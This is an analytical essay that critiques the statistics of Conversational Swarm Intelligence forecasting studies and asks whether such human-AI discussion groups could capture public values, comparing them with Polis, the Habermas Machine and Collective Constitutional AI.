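In the 2026 study, Rosenberg and colleagues tested forecasts against the bookmakers' spread, which is harder than picking the winner. If the Timberwolves are 5.5-point favourites over the Trail Blazers, a bet on the Timberwolves wins only if they win by six points or more. The spread makes the two sides roughly equal bets, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Making a profit requires being right more than 52.4% of the time, because at the study's odds, written -110, a bettor risks $110 to win $100 and breaks even at 110 / 210.

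Excluding the six toss-ups, the groups picked 31 of 50 games correctly (62%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well 5.9% of the time (one-sided p = 0.059). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 74%, so the data are consistent with no skill, but also with accuracy far above the 55% or so that professional bettors rarely sustain, according to the paper. If the comparison is with the break-even rate instead of 50%, the p-value is about 0.11. The paper reports a return of 18.4%, or $918 on bets of $100 per game. With five fewer correct picks, the same bets would have lost $36.

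Rosenberg and colleagues also highlight an accuracy of 68% in the abstract, which they got by dropping the 12 games with the least conversation. The groups had predicted five of those 12 correctly, and 26 of the remaining 38 (p = 0.017). Researchers who choose a subset after the results are in have many to choose from. If a method has no skill and researchers try ten independent ways of selecting games, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 - 0.95^10, or about 40%. A p-value calculated as if there had been only one option is then far too low.

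The researchers already had a reason to look at conversation, because high-confidence picks in the baseball study were 88% right after livelier discussions and 64% right after quieter ones. But that study counted messages and split the games at the average, whereas the basketball study counted characters per person and cut off the bottom quarter. In baseball, low-confidence picks also showed the opposite pattern, with 31% right after livelier discussions and 47% after quieter ones. Over all 59 baseball games, there was little difference, with the groups getting 18 of 29 right after livelier discussions and 16 of 30 after quieter ones. In basketball, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one reported, in the same direction, about 9% of the time.

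The groups chose between a 10-point and a 20-point stake in every game, which would have allowed a better test. If CSI groups know when they are right, as the baseball result suggests, their 20-point picks should have been correct more often than their 10-point picks. The paper breaks down accuracy by favourites and underdogs and by conversation rate, but not by stake, so the most interesting finding from baseball remains untested.

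The paper also doesn't compare the groups with a vote. Everyone made a private prediction before each discussion, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how often the majority of these predictions was right. The 43 people who forecast at least 12 games were right 52% of the time on average, and the groups beat 36 of them. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 58% of the time. Basketball fans read the same news and share the same prejudices, so the real figure could well be lower. The researchers could calculate it from data they already have, but they would also need rooms without relays to tell how much the links between rooms contributed.

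| Study | Headline subset | How the researchers selected it | All scored games | Expected from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey, 2018 (ASI) | 17 of 20 (85%) | Each group named its best pick before the games | 61% of 200 | 55% |
| Baseball, 2025 (CSI) | 21 of 27 (78%) | Predicted margin of 1.5 runs or more; no preregistration mentioned | 34 of 59 (58%) | 55% |
| Basketball, 2026 (CSI) | 26 of 38 (68%) | Dropped the quarter of games with the least conversation | 31 of 50 (62%) | 50% |

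Across the two CSI studies, groups made 65 correct picks out of 109, when the odds implied about 57. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in twelve. This is mildly encouraging, but the samples are much too small to reliably detect an advantage of realistic size. If CSI groups could pick 55% of games correctly against the spread, researchers would need about 600 games for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from coin-flipping.

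### The Polymarket claim

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 51 cents implies a chance of about 51%. In June 2026, Unanimous AI's press release *New Study* (2026) reported that CSI groups had been right on 62% of the basketball games and Polymarket on 55%. Six days later, Unanimous AI called the difference statistically significant.

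The paper doesn't support that description. Its p-value for the comparison with Polymarket is 0.062, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That value is for the 68% result on the 38 selected games, and the same calculation for all 50 games gives about 0.19. Even 0.19 is too low, because the calculation treats Polymarket's score as exact when luck affected it too.

It is also unclear which games the Polymarket figure covers. The paper reports 54.8% for "the same set of 50 NBA games" but doesn't give a count, and no whole number out of 50 comes to 54.8% (27 would be 54% and 28 would be 56%). A score of 23 out of 42 would fit, which would mean that the figure excludes eight of the games.

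Scoring a market this way makes little sense in any case. Rosenberg and colleagues took the team with more contracts as Polymarket's pick, but 100 contracts on the side that CSI chose cost about $49 to $51, so traders were pricing these games as nearly even. Profit is a better measure, and buying 100 contracts on CSI's pick in every game would have earned $634. That beat 96% of simulated bettors who chose sides at random (p = 0.039). This test at least uses all 50 games, but the profit comes from the same 31 wins and 19 losses, so it is not additional evidence. Beating random bettors is also much easier than beating skilled traders.

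### The missing comparison with AI

AI forecasters may now be a more important rival to CSI than markets are. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. In a contest run by Lenovo and the video service Migu, 12 AI models correctly predicted 61.9% of the results in 66 World Cup matches, compared with 54.6% for human participants, according to 凤凰网科技's *12大AI集体预测世界杯* (2026). The AI models' score isn't comparable with CSI's 62% in basketball, because predicting a match result is a different task from beating a spread.

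None of the CSI sports studies included an AI forecaster. Researchers could easily add one by giving a current model the latest team news before each game and asking it the same question as the group. A basketball session used 25 to 30 people at about $6.50 each, or roughly $160 to $195 for four forecasts. If a model did equally well alone, there would be little reason to assemble the people.

The radiology study did make such a comparison in 2019. The better of its two AI models got 82% of the X-rays right, not significantly different from the pointer groups' 84%. When the researchers used the model's answers for the clearer cases and gave the radiologists' pointer groups the 20 with the least certain answers, accuracy rose to 91%. People may still add the most where they have information that a model lacks. That is more likely inside a company, where much of what the staff know has never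 been written down, than in a basketball league that journalists cover every day.

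## Could it be used to find out what people value?

People are the best source on what they themselves want, so using CSI to find out what they value is appealing. But there is no outcome against which to check an answer about values. A group that picks the wrong basketball team finds out the same evening, whereas nobody may ever notice that a system has misreported what people care about. The scoring rule and the AI agents therefore need closer inspection when CSI is used to study values than when it is used to make forecasts.

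### Rosenberg's safety argument

Rosenberg first made his case for the pointer method, writing in VentureBeat that a swarm is far more likely than a purely artificial system to share human goals and morals, because people supply the judgement. In a later VentureBeat article, he extended the argument to CSI. He argued that machines may soon surpass people at a wide range of tasks without sharing human values. Developers try to instil those values, for example through Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. But he worries that developers can't predict how long the alignment will last. His alternative is "collective superintelligence", a connected group of people that solves problems no individual could. Human values would be part of it from the start, because people would do the thinking. He wants this work to supplement AI companies' safety efforts.

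In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg adds the more immediate worry that managers may hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to know more, even when those decisions also depend on values.

Rosenberg claims that a human group could rival advanced AI. His safety argument depends on this, because organisations will have little reason to assemble a group of people if a machine does better for less. His direct evidence is the 2023 gumball test against GPT-4, and he wrote at the time that people were ahead "for now".

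A separate claim is that governments or AI developers could use CSI to find out what a population wants. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues suggested using CSI for civic engagement but left the testing to future work. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, saw promise in the older pointer method for setting public priorities. Rosenberg does not propose in these articles that developers train AI systems on what a CSI group decides. That is a reader's extension of his idea, and it is more modest in one way, because the group would only have to report faithfully what its members want, not outsmart a machine.

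To find out what a population values, Conversational Swarm Intelligence would also need a representative sample of that population, which linking chat rooms does not provide. A group's values are those of its members, so a network of 200 oil traders will have the values of oil traders.

### What the 81 voters were answering

The closest CSI study is the 2023 session in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked 81 Republican voters which of six candidates the American public would support most: Chris Christie, Ron DeSantis, Nikki Haley, Mike Pence, Vivek Ramaswamy or Tim Scott. Donald Trump, who went on to win the nomination, was not an option. The voters gave 410 reasons, 266 for candidates and 144 against, and settled on DeSantis.

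This was a forecast about other people, so a voter who wanted Haley could honestly argue for DeSantis because he was better known. Yet the paper describes the scores as preferences and concludes that the group's "preference for DeSantis" was statistically significant. Some of the reasons were about his name recognition, while others were about his record on schools or a personal dislike of him. His average score in the final stage was +1.67, which doesn't show how many of the voters wanted him to be president.

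The discussion changed few minds. About 60 of the 81 voters favoured DeSantis at the outset and 55 at the end, so a quick poll would have found the same winner. The session's main value was the list of reasons it produced. Even if the voters had been a random sample of Republicans, the 68% support at the end would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The margin is wider still because the voters had just spent six minutes persuading one another, so their answers were no longer independent.

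The company's pointer method has been tested on a question about values. *Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of ranking divisive policy issues in Britain: the pointer, a majority vote and a Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns more points the higher they place it. Participants found the pointer's rankings 9.6% more satisfactory than the majority vote's, and people who had not taken part found them 6.5% more satisfactory. But the Borda count did about as well as the pointer, according to Nesta. A ranked ballot is far cheaper than a live session, so CSI would have to do better than a Borda count to justify the extra expense.

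### Majority against intensity

The 2023 scoring rule's tilt towards strong supporters matters most when the question is about values. Suppose ten people discuss options A and B. Six mildly favour A (+1 each), three strongly favour B (+3 each) and one stays silent. If nobody comments on the option they don't support, the averages are

A = (6 × 1) / 10 = 0.6

B = (3 × 3) / 10 = 0.9

and B wins with half as many supporters.

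This can be the right answer. If A is new benches for a park and B is a ramp for three residents who use wheelchairs, the benches would please six people slightly, but the other three couldn't use the park at all without the ramp. Many people would think B is fairer. A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people need each option, so a method that can detect strong needs has an advantage over it.

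People can exaggerate how strongly they feel. If two of A's supporters learn to do this and score +3, A's average rises to 1.0 and A wins. If everybody does it, A averages 1.8 and B 0.9, which reflects only how many supporters each has. Until everybody does, the rule penalises people who describe their feelings accurately. One person's +3 also may not reflect the same strength of feeling as another's, because the model scores only the words.

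Fluent writers may gain an advantage without trying to. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among AI safety priorities. A language model drafted the group's budget. The final budgets were closer to the wishes of simulated people who told their agents to write at greater length (p < 0.001) or to be less cooperative (p = 0.007). Agents gained more influence by stating their numbers plainly than by inflating them. All the speakers were machines, so this is only a hint about how people would fare under conviction scoring. Unanimous AI could easily check whether longer messages earn higher scores for the same opinion.

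Counting silence as indifference also makes the result depend on whether people bother to object to an option they don't much like. In the park example, the six people who prefer benches might also think the ramp is a slight waste of money. If they all say so (-1 each), B's average falls to 0.3 and A wins.

The 2026 basketball rule is less vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration because it gives every participant the same 100% of support to divide. With only A and B to choose from, the six would outweigh the three. But the system would lose the information about how strongly people felt, which made the ramp win, unless the organisers wrote stronger and weaker versions of each option, as they did with the two stakes in basketball.

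Any rule that names one winner can also hide a disagreement that discussion hasn't settled. At the end of the 2023 session, 26 of the 81 voters still favoured somebody other than DeSantis. CSI at least records the disagreement. Its summary for DeSantis listed arguments for him from 62 people and arguments against him from 24. One objection was that he was too polarising to win over moderates. Such a record could be more useful to a government or an AI developer than the winner, because it shows what a compromise would have to address.

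The design also limits one loud person's influence. In a group of 81, a participant who changes their rating of an option from -3 to +3 moves its average by only 0.07. This and the small rooms are sensible protection against individuals, but not against an organised faction with a member in every room.

### The influence of the agents

Surrogate agents choose and reword what they relay, and they may also have too much influence because of what they are. Rosenberg warns in his 2025 chapter that people may trust a remark more because it comes from an AI, and he recommends that agents speak as equals, not as moderators. Thinkscape labels each relayed message with the room it came from, and organisers can audit the messages. It is fairly easy to catch a distorted argument in an audit, but much harder to notice that an agent keeps failing to relay a certain kind of argument.

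A charity experiment suggests how such influence could work. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among three charities drawn from a list of nine. The two studies involved 879 people and $7,200 in real donations. In the larger one, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions: one without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised, and one with an AI facilitator that asked questions and tried to correct problems such as hasty agreement.

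The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they changed how people divided the money. The share given to the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than without AI, and 5.5 points lower with the questioning one (p < 0.001). In the transcripts, the facilitators appeared to repeat unusual proposals and make them sound more official. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating, but the p-value is low even allowing for comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators.

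Participants mostly preferred having a facilitator, often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but the transcripts showed no improvement in how evenly people took turns. So we can't use participants' satisfaction to rule out this kind of steering, and satisfaction is a large part of the evidence that CSI makes people feel heard.

CSI's surrogate agents do less than these facilitators and may have less influence, but they do restate people's proposals. Adding more rooms wouldn't remove a bias, because the same model works in all of them and its errors would tend to be in the same direction. The current system also puts pressure on people in the majority. It favors arguments that challenge a room, so they would mostly hear why their values are mistaken. A good check would be to run recorded discussions through several language models and see whether they relay the same arguments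 and reach the same scores.

### When AI agents join the discussion

Rosenberg also wants AI agents to contribute material of their own. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*, tested "Infobots", agents that answered questions from a stock of baseball statistics. Groups of 25 fans chose fantasy baseball teams in ten sessions. In five of the sessions, every room had an Infobot. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the CSI groups beat 72% of individuals overall. Sessions with Infobots scored slightly higher than those without, but the difference was not significant, and with five sessions of each kind the study could have detected only a very large effect. Contributions were more even with Infobots (p = 0.039), and 85% of participants agreed that the information had made their decisions stronger.

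The newer agents that search the web had a clearer effect. In 2026 Schumann and colleagues randomly assigned agents to half the rooms for each baseball question. Rooms with an agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for rooms without one (p = 0.050). Rooms with an agent did no better on the total number of runs, getting 41.2% right compared with 44.9% for the other rooms.

One discussion shows how facts alone can move opinion. People in one room were leaning towards the Boston Red Sox because they doubted the San Francisco Giants' pitcher. The agent reported that he had pitched well lately, and their support for Boston weakened. Boston won by two runs, within the narrower margin the room finally predicted. The researchers did not design the agent to give opinions, but it still chose which fact to look up and when to mention it. In baseball, people can use the score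 to check whether that helped. If a town were debating whether to allow a data centre, an agent that looked up the tax revenue could lead people to a different conclusion than one that looked up the water use, even if both reported equally accurate facts.

A weaker version of the human-values claim holds if agents only supply facts, because people still decide what matters to them, although the agents influence which consequences they consider. When agents argue for answers, as they did in the World Cup debate, the outcome no longer reflects only what the people wanted. Rosenberg writes in Big Think that AI will make a mixed group's solutions smarter and humans will make them wiser. But the more such a group relies on AI to keep up with other AI, the less its human members can be sure that the reasoning is theirs. It would help to publish the result with and without the agents, and never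 to count an agent's support as a person's.

### Other ways to collect public values

Polis is the most established alternative. Participants post short statements and vote on other people's, and software groups them by how they voted. This shows where a population divides and which statements appeal across the groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that voting can miss the reasoning behind people's views. *Computing consensus* (2026) objects more fundamentally that Polis's developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find rather than something people achieve by talking. Polis remains in use, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Computational Democracy Project* lists it as open-source software, last evaluated in January 2026. Its newer version uses language models to write reports.

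The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, takes people's written opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, including a virtual citizens' assembly. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to gather principles from Americans and trained an experimental model on them. Weinberg called such efforts "promising but still nascent" in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (May 2026).

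| Method | Do people talk to each other? | What happens to disagreement | Use in training or governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Yes, in small rooms | Reasons for and against stay on record beside one winner | None found |
| Polis | No, they vote on statements | Software maps the opinion groups | Source of the principles for Collective Constitutional AI |
| Habermas Machine | No, they write to an AI mediator | Criticisms lead to a revised joint statement | None found |
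| Collective Constitutional AI | No, it used Polis | Principles need broad support to be included | Yes, in an experimental model |

CSI's advantage is live conversation, which is useful for learning what people would think after hearing one another's reasons. To learn what a population thinks today, an organisation should ask people privately, before anyone has influenced them. A CSI project could record both by taking private votes before and after the discussion.

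CSI also shares a weakness with the alternatives that use AI to write up results. Weinberg warns that automated summaries tend to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* reports that language models' judgements of such summaries agree only weakly with people's. Organisers would therefore do better to show participants how the system recorded their views and let them correct it.

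Newer projects have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Rosenberg calls it "profoundly foolish" to replace human discussion with AI interviews and summaries, and an experiment by Anthis and colleagues partly supports him. In the experiment, 746 Americans helped set AI safety budgets in three ways. On a ten-point scale, they rated joining a discussion themselves at 7.6, sending an AI representative at 6.9 and being interviewed by a single AI at 6.1, but the other speakers in the discussion were all AI agents. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried.

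A limited search found no case of a government or an AI developer using CSI to decide how an AI system should behave. The 2026 posts that Unanimous AI features are mostly about forecasts for events such as the Super Bowl and the Oscars. The closest to a question of values is a debate among 100 viewers about the best and worst Super Bowl adverts.
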